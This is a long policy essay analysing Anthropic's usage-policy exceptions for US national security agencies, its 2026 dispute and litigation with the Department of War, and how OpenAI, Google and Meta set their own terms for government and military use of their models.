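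The available information about Claude Gov doesn't show what happened to the limit. Anthropic announced these models in June 2025, a month after Opus 4, but the Department of War had been using them since March, so the earliest versions were probably at ASL-2 and could have been used within the limit. The safety level of later versions is less clear. In its 2026 complaint, Anthropic described Claude Gov as better at handling classified information, working in important languages and analyzing cybersecurity data, but did not give the models' level.

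Anthropic does not seem to have publicly withdrawn or replaced the rule that limits the exceptions to ASL-2 models. In late November 2026, its June 2024 post still included the limit, qualified by "at present". This is weak evidence that the limit still applies, because companies rarely edit old announcements and "at present" implied that the limit might change.

The evidence that it lapsed is somewhat better. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not mention safety levels when it described the Department's terms. In August 2026 the court also noted that the government was discussing collaboration in a range of sensitive contexts on Mythos, which is newer and much more capable than Opus 4.

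The limit most likely ended when Anthropic wrote or revised its terms for Claude Gov. It may still apply under the contract of an agency that signed in 2024 and never renegotiated, but that agency's exception would lose its value as Anthropic retired older models.

Dropping the limit would allow "analysis" to cover more. In July 2024 an analyst might have pasted fifty intercepted chats into Claude 3 Sonnet and asked for a summary. A 2026 model working as an agent could search an agency's whole archive, decide which leads to follow and write the assessment. Both are foreign intelligence analysis, but the second involves many more people's messages and leaves fewer decisions to the analyst. Anthropic had promised to evaluate its government partnerships regularly, so it may well have considered this, but it does not appear to have published any conclusions.

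### The four changes planned in October 2025

In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that Anthropic planned to let national security customers do more. The article relied on one unnamed source, and a company spokesperson did not respond. Anthropic had been considering for months how to adjust its policies as AI models became more capable and reliable, the source said. It planned four changes:

1. Customers such as the Defense Department could use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations, with a human in the loop.
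2. Claude could make recommendations about foreign intelligence that an agency had collected, as well as analyze it.
3. Customers could generate content for military purposes, such as war games and training materials for officers.
4. Customers could explore possible future uses in sandboxes, which are closed test environments. Anthropic had previously restricted this.

Anthropic adopted the first change in some form. The district court listed offensive cyber operations among the uses that the Department's terms permitted as of January 2026. The Axios source said that in October agencies used Claude only for tasks like analyzing cyber threats, so Anthropic probably gave the permission between then and January. But the terms may already have allowed more than the agencies were doing.

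It is less certain that Anthropic required a human in the loop. The court did not mention such a condition. In its complaint, Anthropic described Claude as "autonomously completing complex software engineering projects" for offensive and defensive cyber operations, but writing software without supervision is different from using it without supervision. For example, Claude could write a program overnight to break into a terrorist group's server, and an agency operator could decide in the morning whether to run it. A human would clearly be in the loop. If the operator instead approved the whole operation once and Claude then chose each computer to break into next, the requirement would be a much weaker check.

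The court's description does not confirm the other three changes, but a February 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive gives some support for two of them. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that the Department and other national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning, and cyber operations.

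Anthropic probably adopted the second change too, because operational planning means working out what to do, and it would be strange for the terms to allow that while forbidding recommendations about intelligence. This goes well beyond the 2024 permission, since Claude could now recommend which of a militia's phones an agency should tap next.

The Department's terms also permitted "certain intelligence collection", which was not among the four changes. The court did not explain the phrase. It might cover advice on which phone to tap, or it might let Claude gather information directly, such as posts from foreign websites.

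The evidence for the third change is mixed. "Modeling and simulation" could easily include war games, but it could also mean calculating how a new aircraft will fly. Some of the planned content had never needed special permission, because Anthropic had suggested in June 2024 that governments use Claude to create realistic training scenarios. The new permission presumably mattered for material that might break the rules on weapons or battlefield management, such as an exercise where officers plan an air strike.

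There is little evidence about sandboxes. In July 2025, Anthropic agreed to build prototypes for the Department for up to $200 million, but that was three months before Axios described sandboxes as restricted. Anthropic was at least willing to explore uses that its terms ruled out. Amodei said the company had offered to work with the Department on making fully autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted.

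### The government addendum

Anthropic's looser terms for national security customers are in a supplement to its Usage Policy. The company called this supplement a "government-specific addendum" in its complaint of 9 March 2026 but did not date it there. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) helps date the supplement, because the court found that the government-specific policy had restricted the Department's use of Claude Gov since March 2025.

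The addendum may be older than that. Agencies started using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, when an Anthropic employee confirmed that the June terms applied. The addendum could have contained those terms from the beginning, or Anthropic could have written it for Claude Gov a few months later.

In the complaint, Anthropic said the addendum permits using Claude to analyze "lawfully collected foreign intelligence information". The June 2024 wording was "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". The legal condition now applies to how the information is collected rather than to the analysis.

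The difference in wording could matter to an American professor whose emails are in a foreign minister's lawfully intercepted mailbox. Under the 2024 wording, an analyst searching the mailbox for the professor's political opinions would need legal authority for that analysis. Under the wording in the complaint, the agency might argue that lawful interception was enough. But the newer wording would more clearly exclude messages intercepted illegally. Anthropic was summarizing the addendum for a court, so the full text may well contain both conditions.

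Anthropic introduced this permission with "For example", the same phrase that started the argument on LessWrong. This time there were other permissions, as the court's later findings on cyber operations and collection confirm.

The table compares the June 2024 exceptions with the publicly known parts of the Department's terms and with the terms Anthropic was willing to accept in the failed negotiations. Those talks began in the fall of 2025 over a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department then demanded permission for all lawful uses in every deployment.

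| Subject | June 2024 exceptions | Department terms by January 2026 | Anthropic's offer in the negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Allowed if legally authorized | Allowed for lawfully collected information | Any lawful use |
| Intelligence collection | No exception | Some allowed | Any lawful use, except mass surveillance of Americans |
| Disinformation | Banned | Not public | Any lawful use |
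| Weapons | Design and use banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned; other terms not public | Only lethal autonomous warfare banned |
| Censorship | Banned | Not public | Any lawful use |
| Domestic surveillance | Banned | Mass surveillance of Americans banned; other terms not public | Only mass surveillance of Americans banned |
| Cyber operations | Malicious operations banned | Offensive operations allowed | Any lawful use |

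Anthropic said in the complaint that its Usage Policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans "by its terms". That description is generous, because the June 2024 policy mentioned neither. Its tracking rule clearly covered mass surveillance, but none of its rules on weapons, violence and battlefield management distinguished between autonomous weapons and those under human control.

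The government has hardly disputed what the terms said. The district court listed them among the undisputed facts, so they are better established than allegations in a complaint. It is somewhat unclear who had agreed to them. Anthropic claimed that the Department itself had, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* likewise places the two limits in the Department's contract. But the court's August findings refer to the Department's platform partners. Anthropic had both kinds of agreement by then, so each description may be right about a different contract.

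The two sides disagreed about what the limits meant. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

That exaggerates, since Anthropic couldn't stop a mission in progress. But a limit agreed in advance still prevents some decisions a commander could lawfully make, and the Department objected to that in principle. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, which ruled out any addendum with restrictions.

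### How the two limits relate to the five bans

Anthropic kept the five bans when it gave selected agencies one new permission. When a single department asked it to remove all restrictions, it kept only the two limits. Each limit is a narrower version of one of the bans, and the other three bans have no equivalent among the limits.

The weapons ban narrowed the most. In June 2024 Anthropic ruled out the design or use of any weapon. In 2026 it objected to fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and attacking targets. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy.

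The change would affect the air force with 400 possible targets. Its program for ranking them would not breach the 2026 limit, because a commander makes every decision. Under that limit, Claude could also help design an ordinary missile.

The published statements don't specify how closely a human has to check each target. If Claude picked targets from drone video and an officer approved 200 an hour, each with a click, the officer would be formally in control but would have only 18 seconds per target. Anthropic's complaint refers to lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight", and the Department could argue that approving each target with a click counts as oversight.

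The surveillance limit is narrower than the 2024 ban in two ways. It covers only mass surveillance, so an agency could use Claude to track one Houston landlord's movements if the law allowed it. It also covers only certain people, though Anthropic's two descriptions of the limit, "mass surveillance of Americans" and "mass domestic surveillance", don't cover the same ones. Tracking every foreign student in the United States would be domestic surveillance, but the students would not be Americans in the ordinary sense.

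Anthropic has not publicly defined "mass" either. A database of every American's movements, built from commercially available phone data, is plainly mass surveillance, and the limit would forbid it even if buying the data were legal. It is less clear whether a list of the 5,000 people who attended a protest would count. The agency might call that an investigation of one event, but most of the people on the list would have done nothing to attract suspicion.

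Anthropic also gave different reasons for its two refusals, which affects how long each is likely to last. Amodei's main argument against fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is too unreliable, though he said such weapons might one day "prove critical for our national defense". In the complaint, Anthropic wrote that Claude could not do such work responsibly "at least at present". Anthropic had also limited the exceptions to ASL-2 models "at present", and that limit seems to have lapsed within two years. The weapons limit could also lapse once Anthropic considers its models reliable enough, although Amodei wanted better oversight and guardrails first as well.

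The surveillance limit should be more durable, because Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance grows stronger as models become more capable. He called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, but better models could fix that problem.

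### Whether the other bans had become negotiable

Good evidence now supports the inference, made on LessWrong, that Anthropic would compromise on everything except its two "red lines". The district court found in its March order that Anthropic had agreed to allow all lawful uses with two exceptions. In August the court was slightly more cautious, writing that Anthropic had agreed to eliminate "most restrictions" and refused to drop two. Amodei referred in February to the "expansive terms we have proposed", and Anthropic described the two exceptions in a March statement as its "only concerns".

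The government's side of the dispute fits this account. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the federal appeals court in Washington in April 2026 described Anthropic's refusal to authorize the same two uses as what prompted the government's action. If Anthropic had also insisted on keeping its disinformation ban, the Department would have had good reason to complain about that too.

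So the other bans were negotiable, at least for the Department of War. Anthropic had already given up part of the cyber ban, and it was prepared to drop the disinformation and censorship bans and narrow the other two.

It is less clear whether the Department already had permission for disinformation or censorship. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) described autonomous weapons and surveillance as "the two areas" where Anthropic restricted military use at the time, but it was probably summarizing the dispute and is not good evidence about every clause in the contracts. If only those two restrictions had remained when the negotiations began, Anthropic could hardly have agreed to eliminate most of its restrictions during them.

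The terms Anthropic offered would have replaced its bans with the law, which protects some people much better than others. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US military used fake social media accounts to disparage a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines. The June 2024 ban on disinformation would have prohibited using Claude for such a campaign. Under "all lawful uses", Claude could have been used if the Department's lawyers approved the campaign.

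A similar covert campaign aimed at Americans would face a legal obstacle, because Executive Order 12333 forbids covert action intended to influence politics or public opinion in the United States. The First Amendment likewise stops the government from censoring most speech at home, but it offers little protection to a foreign newspaper whose website the military wants to take down during a war. Removing the usage policy's bans on these two activities would therefore have mattered mainly to people in other countries.

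All this evidence concerns one customer. Anthropic might have refused the same terms to the CIA, or to a foreign government with weaker laws. It also made the offer under pressure. The Department wanted every restriction removed, and Anthropic may have given up the bans it cared about less to keep two it cared about more. When the talks failed, it had no obligation to offer the same terms to anyone else. But a future customer now knows roughly what Anthropic was willing to concede, and will probably start negotiations from there.

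### The position in December 2026

The courts have given conflicting rulings. The district court in California blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March 2026 and ruled mostly in the company's favor in August, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted 2-1 to uphold the Department's exclusion of Claude under a different statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

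These cases did not decide what agencies may do with Claude. The district court said in March that it was not the court's role to answer the policy question behind the dispute. In the accompanying order, Judge Lin (2026) specified that the Department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch suppliers. A complete victory for Anthropic would therefore not restore the Department's contract or its addendum.

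The Department, which had the loosest publicly known terms for using Claude, has canceled its contracts with Anthropic. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered the removal of the company's products within 180 days, by early September. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition.

The exclusion also affects much of the Intelligence Community, because the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency are part of the Department. The CIA is not, so the exclusion does not by itself stop the CIA from using Claude.

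No new agreement between Anthropic and an intelligence agency appears to have become public since the dispute began. One seems possible given the talks about Mythos, but the district court did not name the agencies involved or describe any terms. Civilian agencies can again buy Claude through the General Services Administration, and the public rules apply unless they negotiate different ones.

Anthropic's published texts have changed much less than its contracts. The June 2024 announcement and the help-center page with its five bans are still online, and the current Usage Policy still contains the tailoring clause. The addendum remains unpublished, and neither the announcement nor the help-center page mentions the newer permissions. That omission is understandable in the announcement, which is a dated post, but not on the help-center page, which customers consult for the current rules.

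## Arguments for and against exceptions for governments

Anthropic justified the June 2024 exceptions only briefly when it announced them. Read together with later statements by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the announcement contains an argument with four premises:

1. Government agencies have lawful duties that private users don't have.
2. Rules written for the public block some of the useful work those duties involve.
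3. A narrow contract can permit that work without loosening the rules for anyone else.
4. Democracies are safer if their governments have capable AI.

Conclusion: Anthropic should agree to narrow exceptions with selected agencies of democratic governments.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The "unique needs, missions, and legal authorities of governments" that Anthropic cited in its announcement do differ from a private user's. A hedge fund employee who intercepted a foreign finance minister's email would be committing a crime, while an intelligence analyst who reads the same email may be doing a job that Congress funds. But a government's lawful duty doesn't oblige anyone else to help carry it out. Some drug companies refuse to supply their products for executions, even though the prisons are carrying out court sentences.

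The second premise is true at least for warning of military action, because an analyst can't follow foreign officers' messages without breaking Anthropic's rule against tracking people. Relaxing that rule for every customer enough to allow this work would also let a stalker map an ex-partner's movements. The case for exceptions therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which holds only while the contracts stay narrow.

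Amodei argued for the fourth premise in February 2026, writing of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He added that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. His belief is probably sincere, though Anthropic also stood to earn money from the agencies it was helping.

A company can help democracies defend themselves without helping with everything a democratic government wants, and Amodei thinks AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values" in a narrow set of cases. Google and Meta have also appealed to democracy while choosing quite different rules, so appealing to democracy isn't enough to show that exceptions are the best design.

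Overall, the argument for the exceptions as Anthropic first announced them is strong. Few people would object to a government agency using Claude to find traffickers or notice an approaching invasion. The argument is weaker for offensive hacking and intelligence collection, which Anthropic later allowed, because these uses could do more harm and the permission is no longer narrow.

### When the law permits too much

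Anthropic required the analysis to be "legally authorized". Critics object that this is a weak safeguard if the law permits too much, or if the government decides for itself what the law means.

In January 2024, after OpenAI replaced an outright ban on military uses with more general wording, Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of AI systems, objected that the new policy emphasized compliance with the law. Developing weapons and waging war are often lawful, Khlaaf said in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), and the models' errors and biases could still kill civilians.

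In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law, argues that the government is often the only interpreter of the law when it matters. A contractor who disagrees may get a decision months or years later, after the agency has finished what it was doing.

For example, before a court found in 2015 that the collection of Americans' phone records was unauthorized, a company that required only that its customers' uses be legal would have had little ground for refusing to analyze those records.

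Amodei accepts much of this objection, since he refused to allow mass domestic surveillance partly because the law had not kept up with AI.

The best reply is that Anthropic required an agency to obey the remaining bans as well as have legal authority. If Congress passed a law allowing the government to monitor every American's messages, the June 2024 exception still wouldn't permit an agency to use Claude to do it.

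This reply is more convincing for Americans than for foreigners, because none of the remaining bans clearly protects a foreign opposition politician's private messages. Anthropic could have met the objection by limiting the exception to its three examples (trafficking, covert campaigns and military threats) and excluding foreign politics in general. That would also have ruled out some legitimate work, such as preparing for trade talks.

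The government has since adopted a surveillance rule, but it does little to answer the objection. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The administration's earlier directives had no such restriction, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The rule may make commanders more careful, but it does not restrict the lawful surveillance that worries these critics.

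### Whether one exception leads to wider ones

Another objection is that a company that has made one exception will find the next harder to refuse, because by then it will have government revenue to protect and a customer that depends on the product.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, raised a similar concern when OpenAI changed its rules. She told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone still allowed support for the rest of a military's operations. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting systems while claiming no part in the use of weapons.

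In *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026), Tillipman argues that by punishing Anthropic, the government has given other companies strong incentives to accept whatever terms it demands. Competition adds to this pressure. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that at least one rival, presumably Elon Musk's xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want."

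Anthropic's permissions grew from analysis to offensive cyber operations in less than two years, which fits the objection. But the first exception may not have caused the later ones. OpenAI and Google changed their public rules instead of starting with a narrow exception, and both went further than Anthropic. OpenAI dropped its military ban in January 2024 and agreed to "all lawful purposes" in February 2026. Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 and reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose" 14 months later.

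The best reply is that the pressure came from the Department of War and would have come even without the exceptions, since the Department wanted the same terms from all its AI suppliers. Anthropic also limited what it would accept, and lost the Department's business as a result.

I don't think this reply is complete, because the early exceptions probably raised the stakes. By March 2026, according to reporting that Tillipman cites, commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A company that had never supplied the military would not have faced that threat.

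Public pressure can instead lead companies to tighten limits on government use, though not reliably. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI then added surveillance limits to its contract. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The next day, news came out that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified projects.

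Expiry dates would help limit the gradual widening of exceptions. If each exception lapsed after a year, Anthropic would have to decide again whether it was justified, although it would do so under the same pressures.

### Whether a company should limit an elected government

The Trump administration, by contrast, objects to Anthropic's limits. In the Department of War's 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to Gizmodo, an unnamed official had complained in 2025 that Anthropic's policy amounted to a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their work.

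President Trump made a democratic argument for this view in a June 2026 memorandum, writing that the military deserves trust because of an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. Unlike Amodei, a president who misuses AI can be voted out. If Anthropic's leaders disapproved of a naval blockade and wrote a rule against helping with one, they would be making foreign policy without having been elected.

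Amodei agrees that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. His two limits are general conditions that the Department knew about in advance, rather than judgments about individual missions.

Tillipman gives the best reply, which is that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the seller's usage rules are the normal starting point, and the seller doesn't have to give the government broader rights than other customers get. The Department's 2025 agreements with AI companies were "other transactions", a more flexible type of agreement whose terms are whatever the two sides negotiate. Either way, the government is bound only by limits it has accepted.

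The government can also buy from another company. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that the Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies in May. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarizes Judge Lin's August ruling as saying that customers and vendors can each refuse the other's conditions. A company's refusal to sell becomes something like a veto only if no other company has a comparable model.

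This shows that Anthropic was entitled to set limits, but not that contracts are a good way to make surveillance policy. A contract binds only its signatories, who can renegotiate it in private. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also considers them a matter for Congress. Anthropic's limits are easiest to defend as a stopgap until Congress acts.

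The administration's objection is strongest against a company that could switch off a model during an operation. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that American forces depend on. Anthropic couldn't do any of these things to Claude on the Department's classified systems. Its contractual limits might therefore have met that requirement, although they clearly conflicted with Hegseth's strategy.

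### OpenAI: all lawful purposes, with technical controls

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In the new version, OpenAI told users not to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer, but also said it wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

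Anyone can read a change to the public rule, which is one advantage it has over a contractual exception. The Intercept noticed the deletion within days. But the change applied to every military in the world, while contractual exceptions let Anthropic choose which agencies to trust.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the company's classified deal and publishes parts of the contract. The Department may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

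The published contract language is weaker than that list, especially on weapons. Its ban on using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein pointed out on a Lawfare podcast in March 2026 that the Department can change its own guidelines.

OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes won't loosen it. The contract cites the 25 January 2023 version of the Department's directive on autonomous weapons. Tillipman thinks this offers some support for OpenAI's reading but that the published excerpt doesn't settle the question. Trump's June memorandum later ordered an update to that directive within 90 days. If the new version requires less human control, the Department could argue that the contract now permits more,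 and OpenAI would have to argue that the 2023 version still applies.

The surveillance language is stronger. On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The ban covers deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. Its existing agreement therefore did not cover the kind of customer for which Anthropic made its first exceptions.

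Tillipman doubts that the ban is independent of the law, because the Department interprets the laws the ban mentions. She also warns that the word "intentionally" could exclude information about Americans that turns up during a broader task. Both concerns are reasonable, but the ban's second sentence specifically covers buying information about Americans, which is often legal. That makes the ban harder to read as a mere restatement of the law.

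OpenAI relies more on technical control than on this wording. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, and involves engineers with security clearances. It can update its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect prohibited uses, and says it can independently verify that the Department respects the red lines. Anthropic had nothing comparable for Claude Gov.

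OpenAI also argues that a cloud model can't power fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. Relying on the cloud is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its connection, but less of an obstacle for a system that chooses targets in a data center and sends the coordinates to a drone.

If a filter blocks a lawful request, it is unclear whether OpenAI's discretion or the Department's right to all lawful uses prevails. The Department has already tried to settle this in its own favor. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Department requested a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected that language. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation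 hours later.

Tillipman noted the irony in March that the Department rejected Anthropic's limits on the grounds that a private company shouldn't constrain the military, then accepted an arrangement that may give OpenAI more practical control. The June memorandum added to the irony, because agencies are now supposed to rule out the kind of control a company has when it can block requests on its own servers.

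### Meta and Google

In November 2024, Meta took the approach closest to Anthropic's. NDTV reports that Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, forbids uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage". Meta kept that ban for other users and made an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors.

In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, justified Meta's exceptions by citing American security and the hope that the world will build on American open models instead of Chinese ones. He named 14 partner companies, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Another partner, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which goes well beyond analysis. Clegg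 said countries should use AI ethically and in line with international law, but he did not name any use that would remain prohibited for excepted users.

Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, argues that the decision appears to contravene Meta's own policy and creates a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. The first point is partly a formal objection, because a company can waive its own rules. The bigger practical problem is that once an agency downloads Llama and runs it on its own computers, Meta can neither see how the agency uses the model nor take it back.

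Google had a public pledge rather than a rule for customers. In principles first published in 2018, it promised not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It removed both promises in February 2025. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). Two executives wrote in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post published with the change, that democracies should lead in AI development.

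The latest known terms come from press reports about Google's classified deal with the Department in April 2026. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, which relies on one anonymous source, describes the deal as allowing any lawful government purpose, without exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, however, quotes reported wording in which the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Reuters could not verify the report.

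The reported clause is weak in two ways. It uses "should not", which usually expresses a recommendation in a contract, instead of "shall not", which would be an obligation. And if the phrase about human oversight applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the clause allows mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone supervises it.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the latest publicly known terms for US national security customers. Anthropic's row describes its position before the Department canceled its contracts.

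| Developer | Terms | What the public can see | Who decides | What is never allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public rules, loosened by contract for selected agencies | The public rules and the 2024 exceptions; the later terms only in part, through lawsuits | Anthropic, before it signs | Mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, though the public policy guarantees neither limit for government contracts |
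| OpenAI (2026) | All lawful purposes, with technical controls | Excerpts that OpenAI chose, and redacted documents | The government interprets the law; OpenAI runs the filters | Three red lines, with weaker contract wording on weapons |
| Google (2026, as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Leaked wording | The government | Nothing firm |
| Meta (2024) | Military ban waived for US agencies and contractors | The general ban, the exception and the partners' names | Meta chose the users; they choose the uses | No published list |

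None of these companies has been very open about its contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages of contract documents covering Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. All-lawful-uses terms may be less transparent than they look. The rule fits in one sentence and the laws are mostly public, but the public may not know how an agency's lawyers interpret those laws, as happened with the phone records.

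Suppose the Department buys phone location data for everyone in an American city and wants to use an AI model to work out where each person goes. If this is lawful, a contract that allows all lawful uses, with no other limits, permits it. Meta's exception has no published rule against it, and Google's reported clause discourages it but does not forbid it. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance forbids it, and so does OpenAI's amended contract on its most natural reading.

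Anthropic's limit doesn't apply if the Department wants to track one landlord in Houston, but OpenAI's does, because it covers deliberate tracking of any American. On paper, OpenAI's surveillance rule is now broader than the one Anthropic lost its contracts over, but Anthropic's weapons rule is firmer because it doesn't depend on Department policy.

Under terms that allow all lawful uses, commanders know that a supplier won't interfere with a lawful order on ethical grounds, and elected officials remain responsible for the rules. These advantages matter most where the law is clear and courts can enforce it in time, and least in secret surveillance and work involving foreigners abroad, both of which intelligence agencies do a great deal of.
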